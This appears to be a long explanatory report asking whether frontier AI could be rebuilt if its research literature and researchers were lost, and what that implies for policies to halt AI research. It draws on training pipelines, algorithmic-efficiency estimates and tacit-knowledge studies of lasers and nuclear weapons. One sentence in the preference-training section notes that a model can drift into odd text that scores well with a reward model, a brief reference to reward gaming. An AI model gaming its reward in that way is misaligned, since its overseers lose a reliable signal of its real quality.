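# Could frontier AI be rebuilt if its literature and researchers were lost, and what would that mean for slowing research?

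## What would be lost, and what would remain?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. In 2026 they are the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals. Building one takes specialised chips, a lot of text, written methods, software, and people who know how to make these work together. Suppose the research literature vanished, or the researchers retired or a law barred them from the work, while the chips and money remained. How much of today's capability could a well-funded group recover, and how long would it take?

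The question matters for policy because some people who think advanced AI could destroy humanity want governments to stop the research. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of draft proposals on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI progress to better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms. It proposes using law and social taboo to stop work on better algorithms. It guesses that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, but concedes that a cautious count could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Dispersing these people would set the field back a long way if their skills are rare and slow to regain, but suppressing the knowledge may delay the field by little more than a year or two if a competent group of newcomers could rediscover it in that time.

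### Making a frontier model

Two public accounts follow the process from end to end. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a family of mid-sized models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its flagship, describes a much larger system, which DeepSeek put about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. The leading companies appear to follow the same broad sequence. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes it as common to both closed and downloadable frontier models.

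The first step is to collect text, which software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). The Olmo team assembled about 9 trillion cleaned tokens from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories, and selected a training mix of roughly 6 trillion. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion. To judge which text helps, Ettinger and colleagues trained small models on candidate mixes and compared their scores. This step needs raw text (much of which is on the open web), software that can filter trillions of tokens, some chips for the trial runs, and someone who can judge data quality.

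Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network in which each token's internal representation draws on the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. The network takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every possible next token, and training penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that actually follows:

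loss(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and nudges the whole set that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇loss(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the nudge. The program then loads the next batch of text and repeats the step. Real runs use refinements of this rule. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or nearly 700,000 steps. Training used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35.

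Practitioners measure the size of such a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. That gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for Olmo 3 and about 10²⁵ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate counts only the 49 billion it uses on any one token.

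A run of that length needs people to watch it. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the part of the network that routes each token to a group of parameters. Capping certain internal values at 10 worked, as did routing tokens with slightly out-of-date parameters, but the company left open the question of why.

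A pretrained model continues text and does little else on command. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes it as "knowledge without behavior". Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, repeats the same next-token procedure on a much smaller set of worked examples, each a request with a good answer. It needs far fewer chips than pretraining. The Olmo team tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Most of the effort goes into the examples, which people used to write and other models now often write. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the computing used to make and filter the synthetic data for Olmo 3's later stages at about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. Training the 32-billion-parameter model itself took about 1.4 million chip-hours, on a different kind of chip.

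Some qualities, such as tact or clarity, are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, and for these companies turn to human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. The tuned model produces several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the first model to maximise

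E[reward] − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

where the KL term measures how far the new model's output has drifted from the old one's and β sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty a model can wander off into odd text that happens to score well. Companies rarely do this once; they keep collecting preferences and retraining. The human labour is a real input, but it leaves a copyable residue. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages, took its prompts from an existing public dataset and its scores from a reward model that anyone can download, and needed no new human labels at all.

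In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that uses task-specific checkers where answers are right or wrong, and a judging model that compares the response with a fixed reference where they aren't. As *What Broke & Why* explains, reinforcement learning can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, so rebuilding would also depend on the earlier stages of training.

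This stage also needs the most supporting infrastructure. One set of chips generates attempts while another updates the model's parameters, and the attempts need somewhere safe to run. DeepSeek built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined more than ten of them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

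The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. It requires the parameters, a serving program and chips. Millions of users need a great many chips, but a few dozen researchers would not need many. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the smaller DeepSeek model, which still has 284 billion parameters, on a single server with four AMD accelerators, at about 1,300 tokens a second shared among 64 simultaneous requests.

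The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 56 days from the first training step to the final tests, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the cluster at $2.75 million. The 56 days cover only applying a recipe they had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Even then they had to find some settings by trial because, as they acknowledge, there is little theory to guide the later stages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that large companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than on final training runs or serving users. A group without the recipe would need that research compute again.

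### Written knowledge and working knowledge

Explicit knowledge is recorded in papers, manuals or programs, where a stranger can copy it. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people carry with them and pass on mainly by working together.

Explicit knowledge can be enough to repeat much of a model's training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the traces that training data leave in a model, reran the later training stages of a small model from the generation before Olmo 3. It started from a saved intermediate version, used the Allen Institute's published settings, and fed in the same files in the same order, except for passages that were swapped on purpose. All of this came from public files, but few frontier companies publish such material.

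Claims for the other side tend to be vaguer. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, a post on a law blog, reproduces a press account of Meta's attempts to hire star researchers, in which one unnamed source describes the "tribal knowledge" of the best of them as almost impossible to replicate. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and comes from a hiring race, where scarcity pushes up everyone's pay. DeepSeek's trouble with its training run is a more solid example, and it also shows that such knowledge can be written down. Experienced engineers had to discover that capping a few values would steady the run, but the company has since published the cap, and anyone can now copy it in a line of code.

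The stock of research is everything the field already knows, and the flow is what new research adds each year. Losing the literature would destroy part of the stock, while a ban on new experiments would cut the flow but leave the stock intact.

### Four cases

The difficulty of rebuilding depends on what is lost. Case A removes the staff of the frontier companies and all of those companies' unpublished knowledge. Case B removes every machine-learning specialist in the world but leaves the papers, code and models. Case C removes the specialists, papers and code but leaves trained models and the chips to run them. Case D also removes the trained models.

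| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-company staff | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| Other machine-learning specialists | remain | gone | gone | gone |
| Research papers | remain | remain | gone | gone |
| Machine-learning code | open code only | remains | gone | gone |
| Trained models | open-weight only | remain | remain | gone |
| Chips and chip factories | remain | remain | remain | remain |
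| General science, and the memory that it once worked | remain | remain | remain | remain |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Case B spares the closed models and private code that Case A deletes, so it isn't simply a worse version of Case A. "Code" here means machine-learning code. Operating systems, compilers and chip drivers count as general technology and survive. Ordinary text on the web also survives, though it seems natural to treat the carefully filtered training sets as lost with the code.

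A model without a program to run it is a very large file of numbers. Case C therefore differs much from Case D only if the serving program survives along with the model, and the rest of this report assumes it does. The surviving models would also contain some of the deleted literature. DeepSeek emphasized scientific papers and technical reports in its training text, and the Olmo team added a large collection of academic PDFs to its own. A model trained on such text can reproduce part of it, with errors.

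Even in Case D, the rebuilders have a valuable clue, because anyone who had read a newspaper in the 2020s would have a fair idea that predicting the next token on a large enough scale can produce capable AI. The field's pioneers had no such assurance. The definition of Case D is weak on how much the surviving memory contains. Remembering that "someone once built machines that could talk" would help the rebuilders much less than remembering that "they trained transformers on most of the internet with gradient descent".

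All four cases assume that chips and the factories that make them survive, because we would learn little about the value of AI research from a world that first had to rebuild its chip industry. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, only a few firms can fabricate AI chips, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced ones. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper estimates that copying this supply chain would take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. It presents its whole plan as a first draft, so the figure is rough, but a delay anywhere near it would far exceed the time a group needs to rediscover a training method.

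### A fixed level or a moving frontier

Rebuild time is how long a well-funded group would need, counted from the loss, to regain a stated level of capability. That level can be the one reached by a fixed date, such as 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap". To regain Astra's level, a group would have to build a model that does as well across the same range of work, but it wouldn't have to recreate Astra itself.

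Catching up with a frontier that had kept moving is harder. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates the company's previous three releases that year to April (GPT-5.5), July (GPT-5.6) and early September (GPT-6). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and Anthropic and Google shipped new flagships in the same fortnight. A group that regained the September level a year late would be well behind.

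Rebuilders would need longer to catch up with the moving frontier than to regain the fixed level, and the difference depends on how fast they work. Suppose an undisturbed frontier advances by one unit a year, D units are lost, and rebuilders recover r units a year. They regain the fixed level after D/r years and, if r is greater than 1, catch up with the moving frontier after D/(r − 1) years. If three units are lost and rebuilders work three times as fast as the original researchers, they regain the fixed level in one year and catch up in a year and a half. If they work only one and a half times as fast, they regain the fixed level in two years and catch up in six. These numbers are invented, and real rebuilders would probably slow down as they ran out of known results to recover, but the example shows that a modest disagreement about speed can lead to a very large one about the time needed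 to catch up.

Which target matters depends on who suffered the loss. If one company or country lost its researchers, the moving frontier is the actual progress of its rivals. If the loss was worldwide, the moving frontier is an estimate of where AI would otherwise have been, which is needed to measure how much a suppression policy delayed progress.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has run the experiment. All the evidence is indirect, and most of it bears on the milder cases.

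Case A has the best track record, because outsiders often copy frontier companies. Epoch AI points to a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and to several companies that followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. These copyists had trained colleagues and a full literature, so their speed is weak evidence about a world without either. Some companies also still have to search for what works even when they can copy others. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. Some copying also relies on distillation from a rival's model, which is relevant to both Case A and Case C, since models survive in both.

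The closest comparisons for Case B, where the documents survive but no practitioners do, are other fields that lost their skilled people and later tried to recover the skill from written records. Tests of AI systems doing AI research are relevant to Case C and, to some extent, to Case B. However, those tests normally give the AI system working code and a library, and in Case C it would have neither.

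Case D has the least evidence. Algorithmic efficiency is measured by how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. These measurements indicate how much more compute a group would need if it had to start again with old methods, but not how long it would take to find the new ones. The only full record of that search is the field's history, which probably overstates the time because the original researchers had far weaker chips and couldn't know which of their ideas would work.

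## How much of today's capability comes from ideas rather than computing power?

Language models have improved because developers trained them with far more computing power and found better ways to use it. We have to separate these two causes to say what a group would lose if it lost the research literature. Researchers usually measure an idea by how much training compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, it counts as a factor of three.

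In the simplest account the factors multiply, which gives a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a training run that uses C FLOP t years after the reference date has an effective compute of C × gᵗ. With g = 3, 10²⁴ FLOP used in 2025 are equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in 2023. Because the gain also includes better training data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates, calls it "software progress" rather than "algorithmic progress". Nobody knows g well. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the published estimates between 3 and 60.

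### Fitting the trend

The standard estimate is the one that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, since text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants found by fitting the formula to real models. Raising N or D shrinks one of the two fractions, with diminishing returns.

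Ho and colleagues added ideas to the formula by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. A billion parameters in a 2020 model then count for more than a billion in a 2015 model do. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted a formula for a model's loss on standard collections of text to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most later writers round to 3.

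From 2014 to 2023, the same trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods. Physical training compute grew roughly a million-fold in that time, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a little under two-thirds of that growth came from physical compute. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000-fold figure, and they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The researcher Parker Whitfill later criticized the fit for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI calls this criticism potentially devastating, and correcting for it could make the estimate much higher or much lower.

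### Estimates from newer models

Loss on old text collections says little about coding or mathematics, and individual tests of those skills become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took.

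Their next step was to relate capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. Finding k requires models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which family is used to calculate k. It is 5 with the first Llama models, 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

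Better methods seem to account for slightly more than half of the growth in frontier capability. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 with training compute held constant, though that estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributed a much larger share of capability to compute. They related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to training compute, release date and developer. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of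 a little over 3 per year.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Training compute for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold in the period Mertens and colleagues studied, which makes a factor of 7.5 look small. The last frontier model they covered was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they found inefficient by the company's own standards. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have since kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little. The share due to ideas depends on how fast compute was growing, so it's a poor guide to what would remain if the ideas were lost, and the annual factor is more useful.

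The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher identified every model that reached that level with less training compute than any before it, then drew a line through those records. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, while a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. Scher's own guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

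The individual lines are very noisy, ranging from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000, and some pass through only two models. When a critic attributed the result to two models that used a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, Scher removed them and the median stayed at 16. That answers the objection, but a method that can produce 30,000 gives little confidence in any single number.

### The few ideas that matter most

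None of these studies identifies which ideas produced the gains. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers with one modern component at a time swapped for an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes they tested, such as newer ways of encoding word order or of keeping values inside the network in range, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from everything they tested, including the change to the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

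That left a puzzle, because 7.9 is nowhere near 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training at a range of sizes. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They subtracted the unavoidable loss and fitted a curve to what remained:

transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
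LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute rises, so its advantage grows with scale. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the larger runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

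The second large gain came from correcting how developers split compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on extra parameters. Two years later, a DeepMind team working on a model called Chinchilla showed that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wastes little compute in a small run, but the waste becomes large as runs grow. Followed literally at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it calls for about 110 trillion parameters and only 0.7 trillion tokens, far less text than even Olmo 3 used. That imbalance would waste all but about 1/270 of the compute, according to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive.

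For a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated total gain over the LSTM is a factor of 3,360. Switching to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated gain from the whole decade of progress is only a factor of about 20.

These figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude outside the measured range. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, and a stricter version of the same check gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, and rejects the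 simple product of compute and algorithms on that basis. The direction of the effect is believable, but that conclusion seems too strong for experiments of this size. Ho and colleagues (2025) had too little data to test for the bias and assumed there was none.

If the scale effect is real, the size of a loss depends on which architecture the rebuilders fall back on. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger modern transformers of the type DeepSeek uses, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at about double and does not grow.

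### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly cut in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | one exam, 809 models, 2022–2025 | just over 3× | not stated |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 tests, frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
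| Epoch AI | author's judgement, including later training stages | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | author's judgement, from record-low training runs, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |

The ranges overlap heavily, though they aren't strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements or checks on a single assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found in October that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

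Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's method measures catching up, or how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the target is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its parent model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. Such figures normally leave out the compute used to train the parent. Estimates also depend heavily on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest training run to reach a modest exam score shrank 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones.

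The right figure for rebuilding depends on whether trained models survive to distil from. In Case C a group would keep some of the advantages behind the fast catch-up rates, but in Case D someone would first have to train a strong model without distillation, which is more expensive.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the improvement comes from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so improvement by a factor of 10 a year would put a gap of about a million between them. Epoch AI observes that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gap that large, and attributes most of the improvement to data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about. The direct evidence points to smaller gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison that reported a tenfold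 gain from one new dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

The later stages of training also make the contribution of ideas harder to measure. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics tests. But these models also use much more computing for each answer, which is left out if we count only the compute saved in training. Scher acknowledges this, and cites evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Practice on the tests themselves may also account for some of newer models' scores. A factor of 20 or 60 therefore seems too high for the contribution of ideas alone.

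### Losing nine years of ideas

Suppose a group in 2026 has modern chips but only the methods of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. The compute penalty for losing t years of ideas is gᵗ:

| Years of ideas lost | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | about 7,800 |
| 9 | about 20,000 | about 10 million |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Take one of 5 × 10²⁶. Dividing by the nine-year penalties leaves an effective compute, in today's terms, of

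5 × 10²⁶ / 20,000 = 2.5 × 10²² FLOP at 3× a year
5 × 10²⁶ / 10 million = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6× a year

The first figure is about a fortieth of the compute behind the largest Olmo 3 model. With current methods, it would be enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens. That is about ten times the compute that the most efficient major developer in Mertens and colleagues' data needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guesses, a level that models first passed by January 2023. So a frontier-sized run would produce something like a small chatbot. The second figure would be enough to train a model with about 100 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 model of 2019, on 80 billion tokens. Such a model can write readable sentences, but few people would trust it with any work.

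This calculation can mislead because both rates are averages, and ideas don't arrive evenly. A group that lost everything since 2016, rather than since 2018, would also lose the transformer, so those two years matter far more than most. The factor of 6 also comes from recent models, and nobody has shown that it held in 2018.

The penalty also depends on the size of the run. If the two curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted held up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an LSTM trained with that much compute would match a transformer trained with about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That penalty of roughly 7,000 is close to the answer at 3× a year. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the calculation extends the curves more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assumes modern training text.

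A more serious problem is that old methods may be unable to produce some abilities with any practical amount of compute. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that the measured value of better algorithms rose with the difficulty of the target, because early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best current ones. If a method's performance levels off below the target, no amount of compute will make up the difference, so a compute multiplier can't describe the gap. Language models also owe much of their usefulness to instruction tuning, which estimates based on loss mostly miss because it hardly affects the efficiency of pretraining.

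The example also assumes that the group could carry out the run. Splitting one model's training across many thousands of chips requires software techniques that don't reduce the FLOP needed, so these estimates don't include them. In Cases C and D that software is lost, and until the group rewrote it, much of its hardware couldn't be used for a single large run.

### How far chips could replace lost ideas

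More computing power could make up for losing a year or two of progress in ideas. Losing one year would mean needing 3 to 6 times as much computing power for the same result, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year anyway. Losing two years would mean needing 9 to 36 times as much, which would be painful but conceivable for a rich government.

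Even if training efficiency improved only 3× a year over the nine years since 2017, matching a current run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2017 methods would take 10³¹ FLOP. At the price the Allen Institute paid to train Olmo 3, that would cost about $27 trillion, close to the yearly output of the American economy. At 6× a year, the cost would be 500 times higher. There also wouldn't be enough text. By the usual Chinchilla guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³¹ FLOP would need nearly 6 quadrillion tokens, about 180 times as many as DeepSeek used for its 2026 flagship.

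In these calculations, the group has forgotten everything since 2017, but it may not need to remember much. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, most of the gain up to 2023 came from two ideas that fit in a sentence: using a transformer, and increasing its size and its training text together. The other changes they studied contributed a combined factor of about 2.6, which extra chips could easily make up for. In Case D, survivors who remembered those two ideas would face a penalty hundreds of times smaller than survivors who did not.

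Work on data and on the later stages of training probably accounts for much of the progress since 2023. Extra chips are a weaker substitute for ideas in this work, because a group with more chips can run more trials but still has to work out which examples to collect and which tasks to train on. Researchers have also measured this part of the process least.

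## How much of the knowledge is in people rather than in papers?

Two ideas may account for most of the measured gains up to 2023, but people still have to turn them into a working model. Whether newcomers could do that from documents depends on how much of their skill researchers have written down. Nobody has measured this for machine learning. Sociologists and historians have studied it in physics and engineering, and their findings are the main reason to think that a technology can be lost along with the people who practise it.

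The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *The Less Apparent Component*, published in the intelligence journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that Polanyi feared state control of science and argued that some knowledge was too personal for a state to possess. His argument also implies that a state that can't take such knowledge may still be able to destroy it by dispersing the people who have it.

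### Copying a laser

The best-known study of the problem is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). In it and in later work, Collins followed a new laser design, the TEA laser, from Quebec, where its inventors built it, to laboratories in the United States and Britain. No scientist in the study got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all talked to other scientists, and talking to a go-between who had never built the laser didn't help.

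In a Physics Today *Q&A* published decades later, Collins explained how a correct circuit diagram could mislead. The diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. A newcomer would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the connecting wire would be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode.

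Much of what people call tacit knowledge seems to be easy to write down, but authors leave it out because they don't realise that readers will get it wrong. The instruction "keep this wire short" is an example. Other tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, may really be impossible to put into words.

Even so, unwritten details can hold up experts for a long time. *A little knowledge* (2014), a *Nature* editorial, describes how American and British laboratories couldn't reproduce Moscow physicists' measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals. The dispute lasted through the last two decades of the twentieth century and caused mistrust on both sides. A Glasgow group finally matched the result after the two teams visited each other's laboratories. Both sides had trained specialists and a full literature, so this is a worrying precedent for anyone planning to rebuild a field from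 its papers.

Skills also get built into equipment. Dennis describes how early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often failed unless they had help from someone trained in the inventor's laboratory at Berkeley. Today a factory can buy an accelerator. PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but now any trained user can run it on a machine. If the machines survive, losing the original experts does far less damage.

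### Uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a nuclear weapon takes skills that people pass on in person, and that these might vanish if all design and production stopped for about two generations. In their view, a government that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it, even though the physics and the old drawings would survive. Their argument challenged the conventional view that public knowledge of the physics made nuclear weapons impossible to uninvent.

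Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the original physicists underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of that growth came from extra work the laboratory took on, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

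MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. Designers said that a recruit with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up. The laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it.

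Many of these witnesses had a motive to exaggerate, since they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said that their judgement would decay without testing. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to overstate what the programs could do. A better reason for caution is that most of the designers had worked only on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Simpler designs tolerate more error, so the interviews are a poor guide to how much judgement those designs require.

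Later programmes provide a more direct test. If documents were enough, countries that started with more information should have finished faster than the Americans did.

| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Known help with design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
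| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | none found |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | very little |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb using material from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had Fuchs himself and other Los Alamos veterans, and it initially planned for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 it employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and its bomb differed from the one it had meant to copy.

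The table doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skills, because each of these countries also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually with fewer resources than the United States. In Britain, other parts of the government were also slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that no one can work out from these dates how long the design work alone would take. They also acknowledge that the first test in each new country seems to have worked, which is awkward for their argument.

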